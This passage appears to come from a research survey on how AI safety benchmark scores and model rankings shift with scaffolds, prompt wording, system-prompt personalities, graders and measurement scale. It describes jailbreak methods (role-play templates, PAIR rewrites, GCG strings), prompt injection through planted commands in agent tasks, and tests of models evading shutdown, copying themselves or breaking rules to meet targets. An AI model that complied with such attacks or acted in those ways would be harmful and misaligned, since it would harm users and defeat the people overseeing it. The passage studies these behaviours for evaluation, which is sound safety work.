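The effect of map-reduce also varied greatly between benchmarks. It lowered TruthfulQA scores by 19.3 points and BBQ scores by about 8, raised scores on XSTest and OR-Bench by 8.4, and left the average for sycophancy almost unchanged. But the sycophancy average combines very different results:

| Share of non-sycophantic answers | Direct use | Map-reduce | Change in points |
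| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

In direct use, Opus was the most resistant of the five models and led Llama 4 by 38 points. Under map-reduce, it came third and its lead over Llama 4 shrank to 2.4 points. For these two models, the arithmetic from the email and web-research example gives a scaffold main effect of half a point in either direction and an interaction of 8.9 points.

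One possible cause is that the sub-questions sometimes repeat the user's politics or opinions. Opus's sub-questions did so for 50% of the items and Llama 4's for 26%. Opus resisted the user's view 18.7% of the time when its sub-questions did this and 46.0% of the time when they didn't. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and it doesn't fit every model. DeepSeek's sub-questions repeated the user's views most often, for 58% of the items, but DeepSeek lost only 4.2 points.

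ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the pooled score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as negligible in practice. ReAct had few chances to change the result, because it calls the model again only after the model uses a tool, which happened in about a quarter of the recorded runs.

The multi-agent scaffold had larger effects that partly cancelled out. It raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 points, but on BBQ questions whose passage contained the answer it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. This drop may have come from the critic's instructions, which told it to look for bias. A follow-up experiment showed that the wording inside a scaffold can matter more than its structure. Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and varied only how forcefully the prompts asked the model to check for bias. Mild prompts changed each model's BBQ accuracy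 by less than 4 points. The most forceful ones lowered it by 2.3 points (Opus) to 22.0 points (Mistral), and made models more likely to answer "unknown" when the passage gave the answer. Equally forceful prompts to check for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by up to 18.7 points.

Across the whole study, the scaffold's main effect explains 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the benchmark's. Scaffolds can still do harm in particular cases, as DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst scaffolds. Gringras advises against basing release decisions on one combined safety score, partly because the score's generalizability coefficient, an estimate of how well differences between models would hold up under other conditions, was only 0.251 and very uncertain.

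Gringras also warns that the testing software may have favoured Opus 4.6, the main model used to build it, through small choices about prompts or how answers were read. Without Opus, the map-reduce loss is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. Favouritism probably doesn't explain the interaction, because Opus lost more under map-reduce than any other model. But part of Opus's loss came from answers that the program couldn't read and counted as unsafe, and leaving those out reduces its loss on the multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 to 10.7 points. Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

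### Which edits matter for which task

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) made up to 17 kinds of small edits to the language of items from six tasks. The tasks were working out whom a pronoun refers to, finding names in a text, spotting contradictions in a dialogue, judging film reviews, solving school maths problems and following instructions. Each combination of edit and task had about 100 edited items. GPT-4o wrote the edits, and people checked them.

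Their measure, unrobustness, is roughly the share of items on which a model's answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These are averages, in per cent, over eight models for the first four tasks and five for the last two:

| Edit | Pronouns | Names | Contradictions | Film reviews | Maths | Instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active to passive voice | 26.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
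| Names and customs from other regions | 8.2 | 25.8 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| Capital letters | 7.6 | 11.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Spelling mistakes | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 5.8 |

Passive voice affected the pronoun task, where the model has to work out who did what to whom, far more than any other task. Capital letters affected name-finding more than any other task, though names from other regions affected it even more. Negation, such as adding "not", had the largest effect overall. It changed the result for 30.0% of examples in the contradiction task, 24.4% in the pronoun task, 23.2% in the instruction task, 12.8% in maths and 7.4% in name-finding. A developer who tested only name-finding would have missed that negation did the most damage in other tasks.

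A high figure can mean that an edit made a task easier rather than harder. The 25.8 for names from other regions came mostly from names that the models found more easily after the edit.

The ranking of the models also changed with the task. Averaged over all edits, DeepSeek R1 had an unrobustness of 13.0% on names and 2.0% on maths, compared with 6.4% and 5.5% for Llama 3.1. However, Otmakhova and colleagues ran DeepSeek R1 at a setting that makes its answers vary at random, and Llama 3.1 at one that doesn't. Because they compared only one answer from before each edit with one from after it, some of the changes in DeepSeek R1's answers could have happened without any edit.

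### Phrases with opposite effects in different prompts

*Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals*, an online report from May 2026, describes a reversal within one model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview received each of 76 prompts ten times. The prompts tested for behaviour useful to almost any long-term goal, such as evading shutdown or copying itself. Some versions also included phrases urging the model to think long-term and act as an independent agent.

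| Share of misaligned responses | Without the phrases | With the phrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brief instructions to an AI agent | 78.4% | 55.3% |
| Role as an executive assistant at a startup | 39.5% | 49.5% |

The phrases lowered the rate with the brief instructions and raised it with the assistant role. Each effect had the same direction for all six kinds of behaviour tested, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

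But the added text differed between the two cases. The brief instructions came with a long list of commands, including to avoid ethical considerations and never refuse. The assistant role came with a short remark about the long term and a suggestion that the model consider how the situation affected its ability to pursue its goals. The result therefore doesn't show that identical phrases have opposite effects.

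The model mentioned suspecting an attempt to get round its safety training about as often without the blunt commands (9.2% of responses) as with them (9.7%), though the commands may still have made it more suspicious. It mentioned that it might be in a test in about 1% of responses or fewer with the brief instructions, and in 42% to 65% in the assistant role. Any of these differences could have contributed to the reversal.

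### A personality description in the system prompt

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a harmful request so that a model answers it instead of refusing. Park and colleagues prepared each jailbreak once and sent the same text to seven older open models. They varied only what they call the operational state, by changing the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The system prompt was either the default or one of five personality descriptions, such as a conscientious or an agreeable character.

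For one of the three attacks, they used three datasets of harmful requests. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates across the six system prompts for five of the models:

| | AdvBench (50 requests) | MaliciousInstruct | JailbreakBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 2–58% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6–38% | 7–50% | 2–14% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72–88% | 53–84% | 30–58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38–90% | 69–97% | 60–90% |
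| Vicuna 7B | 94–98% | 91–95% | 82–86% |

Llama 2 7B failed on 2% of the AdvBench requests with the default prompt, but on 58% with the conscientious personality. It never failed on the other two datasets under any personality. GPT-4 graded the AdvBench responses, while the rest were graded by searching for typical refusal phrases. In a check against human raters, the phrase search missed only 13% of successful attacks, so it is unlikely to have turned a rate like 58% into zero.

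No personality was safer in general. The conscientious one raised Llama 2 7B's failure rate by 56 percentage points under this attack but didn't change it under another. Ordinary job descriptions had similarly uneven effects. One raised the rate from 2% to 74% for Llama 2 7B but lowered it from 14% to 12% for Llama 2 13B. Without a jailbreak, the models refused every harmful request, whatever personality the system prompt gave them.

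Park and colleagues also had each of the five personality descriptions reworded ten times and tested the versions on Llama 2 13B. The personalities kept the same order by average failure rate, which suggests that their content matters. The wording seems to matter too, because the reworded versions of every personality failed more often on average than the original, by 6 to 17 points.

### Changing the task or only its presentation

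Some changes to answer format, wording or surrounding software present the same task differently, while others create a different task. The task is the same if the right answer and the information needed to find it stay the same. In that case, a change in the failure rate shows a lack of robustness to the change. Otherwise, the new rate may only show that the new task is harder or easier.

Passive voice, capital letters and spelling mistakes normally leave the right answer unchanged, but negation changed it for 49% of the pronoun questions and 53% of the film reviews, and swapping two people's roles changed it for 82% of the pronoun questions. Otmakhova and colleagues updated the answer key in such cases, so a model had to adapt to the new question. In maths, negation was the only edit that could change the answer. Unrobustness to negation was 12.8%, while no other edit exceeded 4.0%, so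 most of the fragility in maths appeared where the problem itself could change.

Choosing from a list is a different task from producing an answer, so the format differences that Gringras found are largely effects of changing the task. So is the part of the map-reduce loss that restoring the answer options recovers. The format experiment also included a scaffold that sends the whole question to three workers and combines their answers. Using several model calls made almost no difference on average when each call included the full question. With multiple-choice items, models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both directly and through this scaffold. With open-ended items, they gave 843 directly and 837 through the scaffold.

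Forceful instructions to check for bias are harder to classify, because the right answer stays the same but the model has a new reason to avoid giving it. Commands telling Gemini to ignore ethics go further, because they change what the model has been told to do. The personality descriptions are the clearest case of a change in presentation. The harmful requests stayed the same and refusal remained the right response, yet Llama 2 7B's failure rate on the AdvBench requests ranged from 2% to 58% depending on the description.

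## Whether safety rankings hold across benchmarks and graders

A buyer who only needs to choose between models can tolerate failure rates that vary by test if the models' ranking stays the same. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested whether rankings hold across five benchmarks of harmful requests. They separated each benchmark's prompts from its grader and paired every grader with every prompt set, for 25 combinations. Each of 13 open models answered each prompt once, and all five graders scored that answer. A difference between two graders on one prompt set therefore can't come from the model behaving differently.

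All five benchmarks take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, but their graders look for different things. These are the approximate shares of unsafe answers that each grader found in the answers to one prompt set, ForbiddenQuestions:

| Grader taken from | What it counts as unsafe | Unsafe answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ForbiddenQuestions | Giving some kind of answer | 97% |
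| StrongREJECT | Not refusing, and being specific and convincing | 45% |
| HarmEval | Raising an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Scoring 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of policy violation | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Containing specific harmful details | 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions grader called nearly everything unsafe on the other prompt sets too, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out when they compared models.

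Khan and Hadfield-Menell also measured how much a model's unsafe rate varied when they changed only the grader or only the prompts. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for graders and 0.099 for prompt sets, but the evidence that graders matter more is weak. Changing the grader had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and a fair coin lands heads at least 8 times in 13 tosses 29% of the time. A Wilcoxon test, which also accounts for the sizes of the differences, gave p = 0.05, but only in its one-sided form, which tests for a difference in one direction. Several of the models are modified versions of Llama or Qwen, so the 13 aren't independent cases. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive. It does show that the choice of grader has a substantial effect, but not which part of the grader is responsible, since each one combines an AI judge, its instructions, a scale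 and a cut-off.

### The order of the models

A harsh grader can raise every model's rate without changing their order, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared rankings separately. The models at the extremes barely changed rank. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two "abliterated" models, modified to remove their ability to refuse, were always among the four least safe.

The middle of the ranking was much less stable. One model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions depending on the prompts and grader. Another finance model and a medical model each moved across six. Some of this movement is probably chance, since models with similar failure rates can easily swap places, but the three least stable models were all fine-tuned for a specialized field. A company choosing a model for such a field is likely to be comparing models like these, rather than comparing Gemma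 2 with an abliterated model.

Even rewording a grader's instructions can change how models rank on safety. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded every answer under 12 prompts. The prompts varied in whether they asked for a claim-by-claim assessment or one overall judgement, and in whether they gave the grader an expert persona. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings, and all 12 prompts defined harm the same way.

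DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the 12 prompts, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. Most of the variation came from the prompts' wording. For the same model, harmful rates could differ by up to 20.1 points across three prompts of the same type.

To compare two rankings, Zhang used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

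The average τ between two grader prompts was 0.89, which means that on average slightly fewer than one of the 15 pairs formed by the six models changed order. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model and MiniMax M2 the safest in nearly every comparison, while GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 sometimes swapped places. The order of GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.6 was the least stable. Sonnet looked safer by about 3 to 5 points when the prompts asked for a claim-by-claim assessment, but the two were within a point of each other when the prompts asked for an overall judgement. Sonnet was also grading its own answers, so this pair is a poor basis for conclusions.

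In a further test, Zhang divided the 12 prompts among three AI judges, and the average τ fell to 0.74, or about two reversed pairs in 15. This test doesn't isolate the effect of the judge, because GLM-5 graded with all the prompts in the third wording, which had already produced the highest harmful rates when Sonnet used it. The study also has no human labels, so it shows that the prompts produce different results but not which prompt is right.

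Most of the disagreement concerned the 100 requests involving copyright, for which the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points between prompts. These requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so this moved the total by about 10 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. People can reasonably disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful, but there is less room for disagreement about instructions for breaking into a computer.

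### Agreement on fraud and disagreement on privacy

Khan and Hadfield-Menell found a similar divide using the multitrait-multimethod test, which the psychologists Campbell and Fiske published in 1959. If a questionnaire about shyness and a questionnaire about anxiety give similar results, the two traits may be related, or people may answer all questionnaires in a similar way. To distinguish these explanations, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods. If the scores reflect the traits, shyness scores from two methods should agree more closely than shyness and anxiety scores from one method.

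In this study, the traits are categories of harm and the methods are benchmarks. For each category, Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated two average rank correlations across the 13 models: one for the same harm on different benchmarks, and one between that harm and other harms on the same benchmark. The category passes if the first average is higher.

| | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
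| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four of the ten categories pass, but the first seven pass or fail by less than 0.03, which is too little to mean much with 13 models. Malware fails even though different benchmarks rank the models very similarly on it, because models that are safe on malware also tend to be safe on the other harms, which makes the second correlation high as well. The abliterated models probably contribute to this, since a model that can't refuse will do badly on every harm.

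The last three categories are different. On privacy, a model's rank on one benchmark does little to predict its rank on another. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which graders disagreed most and found many borderline cases, such as a question about how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information. Some graders count any substantial explanation as unsafe, while others count only answers with usable steps. The benchmarks' privacy categories may also cover different things, because Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by label.

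### Four tests of AI agents

The strongest claim that safety rankings don't carry over comes from Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. They ran twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful jobs for its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints in order to meet a performance target. These are the published scores for seven of the models, where a higher score is supposed to mean less safe:

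| | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

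To measure agreement among all four rankings at once, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of benchmarks, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank across the benchmarks and the average total. Suppose four benchmarks rank three models. If they all agree, the totals are 4, 8 and 12, so S = 16 + 0 + 16 = 32 and W = 384/384 = 1. If two benchmarks rank the models in one order and two in the reverse order, every total is 8 and W = 0. Tied scores require a correction to the denominator.

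Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 and p = 0.94 for the 11 models with complete results, so random rankings would produce a W at least this high 94% of the time. They conclude that the rankings agree no more than random ones would, and consider this consistent with the benchmarks measuring independent kinds of safety.

A lack of significant agreement is evidence of independence only if the test could have detected agreement. With four benchmarks and 11 models, Kendall's W has to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true rank correlation between benchmarks averaged 0.2, W would typically be about 0.40, and the test would usually fail to detect the agreement. InjecAgent also contributes almost nothing to the comparison, because 10 of the 11 models score zero on it.

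The W of 0.10 is also below the 0.25 that random rankings on four benchmarks give on average, and only about 6% of random sets would score below 0.10. Li and colleagues' published rounded scores give about 0.19 after correcting for ties, which is still below 0.25. W can fall below the chance level when one ranking runs in the opposite direction to the others.

### A score that is probably upside down

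AgentDojo's ranking runs opposite to those of the other three benchmarks. Grok 4.20 did worst of the 11 models on each of those three but appears to be the safest on AgentDojo. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on the other three but appear to follow every planted command on AgentDojo.

The 1.00 most likely means that no attack succeeded. Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as 1 minus the benchmark's "security" score, using a version of the benchmark from Inspect, a library of AI tests. The documentation for Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* describes security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but labels it the "targeted attack success rate", which is the opposite. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence against prompt injection, says the benchmark's security check "requires completion of the specified adversarial goal". If passing that check means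 that the attack worked, subtracting the pass rate from 1 gives the share of attacks that failed.

Results from other tests point the same way:

- Inspect Evals lists an attack success rate of 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model than Opus 4.6.
- In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), the standard kind of attack on AgentDojo succeeded at most 6% of the time against seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.
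- *AgentDyn* (2026) used the attack that Inspect applies by default, in a different set of environments, and it worked on GPT-5.1 5.0% of the time.
- *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested Opus 4.6 itself on tasks that included legal filings, and planted commands succeeded 9.5% to 12.5% of the time.

GPT-5.4's rate in that last test was 58–59%, so a high rate is believable for some models on some tasks. But it is not believable that attackers succeeded in all 250 trials against Opus 4.6.

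Li and colleagues considered whether the scores of 1.00 might be an artefact. They argue that the three models are capable agents that follow all instructions, including planted ones, and note that AgentDojo ranks the models similarly in its banking, travel, Slack and office settings, with τ between 0.76 and 0.92. But those correlations would be the same if the scale were reversed in all four settings.

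Reversing the AgentDojo scores raises W to about 0.56 (p ≈ 0.01), so the benchmarks would agree more than chance predicts. Much of that agreement depends on Grok, which would then rank last on all four. Without Grok, the remaining models all tie on InjecAgent, and the other three benchmarks give W ≈ 0.48, compared with 0.33 expected by chance (p ≈ 0.17). The study therefore supports neither the claim that the benchmarks' rankings are independent nor a single ranking of models by safety.

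Some reversals in the results remain however AgentDojo is interpreted. Llama 4 Maverick obeyed planted commands in 42% of the InjecAgent cases and Grok in 2%, but on ODCV-Bench, Llama 4 misbehaved in 16% of runs and Grok in 67%. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance. A model can therefore resist an outsider's commands poorly but keep to the rules comparatively well under pressure to meet a target, or the reverse.

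### Two jailbreak benchmarks that agree

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, found almost the opposite result. They attacked ten open models with requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench. As well as counting successes, they measured how much computation an attacker needs, in floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). They used three attacks:

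- JailBroken wraps the request in a ready-made template, such as a role-play.
- PAIR has another AI model rewrite the request after each refusal.
- GCG uses the target model's internal numbers to search for a string of text that makes it comply.

The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.96 for attack success under JailBroken and GCG and 0.99 under PAIR. For the two measures based on computation, it was between 0.98 and 1.00. The main text gives a minimum of 0.91, which is lower than any of these detailed results. Only neighbouring models with nearly equal scores swapped places. The amounts of computation needed on the two benchmarks were also similar. To break the final version of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, half the time, GCG needed about 504 trillion operations on HarmBench and 494 trillion on JailbreakBench, while JailBroken needed about 26 trillion and 27 trillion,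 respectively.

This is good evidence that a ranking can hold across benchmarks, but the two evaluations had much in common. Ehghaghi and colleagues used the same three attacks and the same grader, a small Llama model, for both. Only the requests differed, and some of JailbreakBench's came from HarmBench. Attack success rates also varied widely between models, from 31% to 100% under GCG on HarmBench among the nine models tested with all three attacks, so a small shift would rarely change their order.

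When the attack changes instead of the requests, the same study's HarmBench results give a rank correlation of about 0.71 between success rates under GCG and PAIR. Much of the difference comes from one pair of models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra safety training.

| Attack success rate | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG, HarmBench | 36% | 67% |
| GCG, JailbreakBench | 28% | 63% |
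| PAIR, HarmBench | 98% | 75% |
| PAIR, JailbreakBench | 96% | 74% |

On both benchmarks, the extra training made PAIR less effective and GCG more effective. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used harmful requests in ordinary language, which resemble PAIR's rewrites but not the strings that GCG finds.

### Why some benchmarks agree and others don't

Qwen3-4B's results help explain why the studies in this section seem to conflict. A model's score on a benchmark depends on its average safety and on how it interacts with the attack and the grader. If two benchmarks use the same attack and grader, those interactions affect both scores. Under GCG, Qwen3-4B looks safer than its specially trained version on both benchmarks, so the benchmarks agree, although PAIR reverses the order. A correlation of 0.96 between benchmarks therefore shows that the ranking holds for new requests of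 the same kind, but not that it would hold for a new attack.

| What differed between the rankings | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| The requests (Ehghaghi and colleagues) | ρ = 0.96 to 0.99 |
| The wording of the grader's instructions (Zhang) | τ = 0.89 on average |
| The agent's working environment (Li and colleagues) | τ = 0.76 to 0.92 |
| The attack, with the same requests and grader (Ehghaghi and colleagues) | ρ = 0.71 to 0.92 |
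| Requests and grader, for six concrete kinds of harm (Khan and Hadfield-Menell) | ρ = 0.78 to 0.85 |
| Requests and grader, for privacy, politics and hate (Khan and Hadfield-Menell) | ρ = 0.29 to 0.39 |

Here ρ is the ordinary rank correlation, which is usually higher than τ for the same pair of rankings. Because of this, and because the studies used different models, small differences between the rows mean little. It is still clear that rankings agree well when the benchmarks test the same kind of failure in the same way and the graders have a concrete definition of it, but much less when the definition of harm is open to dispute.

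Two models can look equally safe under one attack but differ when the attacker's goal changes. *On Task, Off Track* reports that the standard attack on AgentDojo, a planted command to do something unrelated to the user's task, succeeded 0.7% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.8% against GPT-5.6 Sol. When the planted command was instead to take an incorrect action close to the user's task, the rates rose to 3.4% and 13.7%.

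### How MLCommons built a common test

MLCommons, an organization that maintains shared AI benchmarks, has tried to reduce these problems by standardizing as much of the procedure as it can. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe the result in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They had been unable to reproduce some of the jailbreak success rates that other researchers had published, partly because the studies defined success differently. In some, the model only had to avoid an explicit refusal, while in others it had to make a real attempt at an answer or provide what the attacker wanted.

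The benchmark starts from 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 categories of harm. Each model receives the plain requests and versions altered by known jailbreaks, with the same settings and the same grading. The difference is called the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

Across eight open models, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under jailbreak attacks, an average gap of 7.57 points. Subtracting one rate from the other removes part of the grader's bias. If a model's true unsafe rate rose from 6% to 14%, and the grader wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers, the measured rates would be 10.7% and 18.3%, a gap of 7.6 points, close to the true 8. But answers to jailbreaks can be harder to judge, for example because they are written in code or as part of a story. If the grader wrongly flagged 10%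 of the safe answers under attack, the measured rate under attack would be 22.6% and the gap almost 12 points.

The gap also leaves out how safe a model was to begin with. A model that gives unsafe answers 40% of the time with or without a jailbreak has a gap of zero. Maple and colleagues therefore treat safety on plain requests and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties. Three of the five larger models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. The models may have detected the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to understand the altered requests, or the grader may have made mistakes.

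Maple and colleagues defined unsafe answers using an existing MLCommons safety standard. The standard gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harm as acceptable and one for whether it helps someone carry it out. Rules that vary by category of harm then turn the two scores into a verdict. An answer that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it gets a low first score and a high second score. Two of the graders that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared differ in roughly this way, since HarmEval's checks for ethical concerns and JailbreakBench's checks for harmful details. Separate scores can show whether a disagreement is about the answer's attitude to the harm or the help it gives.

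Maple and colleagues checked their automated grader against human labels and found that AI judges tend to mark safe answers as unsafe. The grader's error rate was still above their target. They also found that one of the eight tested models had helped write the prompts for one attack, which may have made that model look less resistant than it is. They have published an overall grade and a resilience gap for each model, and results for each category of harm averaged over all models. They are withholding each model's results by category until they can give margins of error that include the grader's mistakes, partly because each category rests on only 24 original requests.

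## When apparent task dependence comes from the scale or from chance

Even if the failure rates reported so far were all recorded correctly, they may overstate how much the comparison between models depends on the task. Percentage points are only one way to compare failure rates, and a gap between models that varies by task in percentage points can be constant on another scale. Short tests can also rank two models in the wrong order by chance.

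### One pair of models on several scales

Suppose models A and B have these failure rates:

| | Sorting email | Web research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's failure rate | 5% | 40% |
| B's failure rate | 10% | 58.5% |
| Difference in points | 5 | 18.5 |
| B's failures compared with A's | 2.0 times as many | 1.46 times as many |
| B's successes compared with A's | 5% fewer | 31% fewer |
| B's odds of failing compared with A's | 2.11 times as high | 2.11 times as high |

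B's disadvantage in percentage points is nearly four times as large on research as on email, but the ratio of B's failure rate to A's is smaller on research. The odds of failing are p/(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. On email they are 5 to 95 for A and 10 to 90 for B, so B's odds are 2.11 times A's. The ratio of odds is the same on research. B's log-odds are therefore 0.75 higher than A's on both tasks, and the interaction with task that appears in percentage points is absent in log-odds.

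The measures disagree in the same way if the first two rows describe one model before and after someone rewords the questions. Its accuracy drops by 5 points on email and 18.5 on research, or 5% and 31% in relative terms, but the rewording multiplies its odds of failing by 2.11 on both tasks.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, illustrated the problem with an imaginary memory experiment. Between 5 and 20 seconds after learning something, the probability of a correct answer falls more for people in one condition than in another, so the first group seems to forget faster. But forgetting is a loss of stored information, and nobody knows exactly how stored information translates into the probability of a correct answer. Loftus drew four possible curves for this relationship. Under two of them the first group does forget faster, under another both groups forget equally fast,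 and under the last the first group forgets more slowly.

Psychologists largely ignored the warning. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) examined 66 significant two-by-two interactions from one year of a journal on ageing. Only four were clearly interactions that no change of scale can remove. The researchers also showed a removable interaction to 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, and only four recognized it as removable.

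The right scale depends on the question. A company that gives B 1,000 jobs of each kind will have 50 more email failures and 185 more research failures than it would with A. Those extra failures are real, but the larger gap on research doesn't show that B is especially weak there, because B's disadvantage in log-odds is the same on both tasks.

### Why a reversal survives a change of scale

No rescaling of this kind can remove a reversal. Let f be any function that preserves order, so that a higher failure rate always gets a higher value, and apply it to all the scores. If A fails less often than B on email and more often on research, then

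f(A on email) < f(B on email) and f(A on research) > f(B on research)

The gap between the models still has opposite signs on the two tasks. Without an interaction, the gap would be the same on both, so no choice of f removes the interaction. This argument fails if the two models' scores are rescaled differently, which could happen if a grader were harsher on one model's writing style.

An interaction is also non-removable if the order of the tasks differs between models, even when the order of the models is the same on every task. Suppose A's failure rate rises from 10% on email to 30% on research, while B's falls from 60% to 50%. A is safer on both tasks, but research is harder than email for A and easier for B.

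Suppose two models are tested on two tasks and all four rates differ. If the same model has the higher rate on both tasks, and the same task has the higher rate for both models, some order-preserving scale will make the gap between the models equal on both tasks. A sceptic who attributes the task dependence to the scale still has to justify using that one. In *Interpretation of interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) warn against removing an interaction by choosing a scale that is very hard to interpret, and point out that people who count only reversals will overlook other important interactions.

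With three models and three tasks, an interaction can be non-removable even though nothing changes order. These failure rates, in per cent, come from an example by Loftus:

| | Email | Coding | Research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 35 | 55 |
| B | 45 | 50 | 65 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 90 |

A is the safest model on every task and research is the hardest task for every model, but no scale makes each score the sum of a model's part and a task's part. C fails more often on coding (70%) than B does on research (65%), so such a scale would require C + coding > B + research. B fails more often on email (45%) than A does on coding (35%), so it would also require B + email > A + coding. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the shared terms gives C + email > A + research. But C fails less often on email (50%) than A does on research (55%).

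### Floors and ceilings

The same odds ratio produces a smaller percentage-point difference when failure rates are close to 0% or 100%. If A's failure rate is 0.1% and B's odds of failing are again 2.11 times as high, B's rate is only 0.21%. If each model is tested on 100 prompts, there is a 73% chance that neither fails. Both models would then look immune, although no failures in 100 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.

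In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models with a single role-play jailbreak, and 11 of them refused every request. After adjustment for general knowledge, the correlation between the models' resistance to the jailbreak and their safety on AgentHarm was 0.50. When they averaged over three jailbreaks, no model had a perfect score and the correlation rose to 0.72. Part of the apparent disagreement between the two tests arose because the single jailbreak was too easy to separate half the models.

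A model can also look stable because it already fails nearly every time. In the personality tests by Park and colleagues, Vicuna 7B's failure rate on AdvBench varied only from 94% to 98%, while Llama 3 8B's varied from 72% to 88%. Yet the odds of failure varied by a factor of about three for both models. But log-odds also magnify noise near 0% and 100%, and are infinite at those two values. Vicuna's 4-point range is a difference of only two requests out of 50.

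### How often chance reverses two models

Suppose A's true failure rate is 10% and B's is 12%, and each model gets 100 prompts. The number of failures varies from test to test, with a variance of np(1 − p):

- A averages 10 failures, with a variance of 100 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 9.
- B averages 12 failures, with a variance of 100 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 10.56.
- B's lead in failures averages 2, with a variance of 9 + 10.56 = 19.56 and so a standard deviation of 4.42.

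The true gap is less than half a standard deviation. Under the normal approximation, B has fewer failures than A in about 29% of tests and the same number in 8%. If a coin toss settles the ties, the ranking is wrong about a third of the time.

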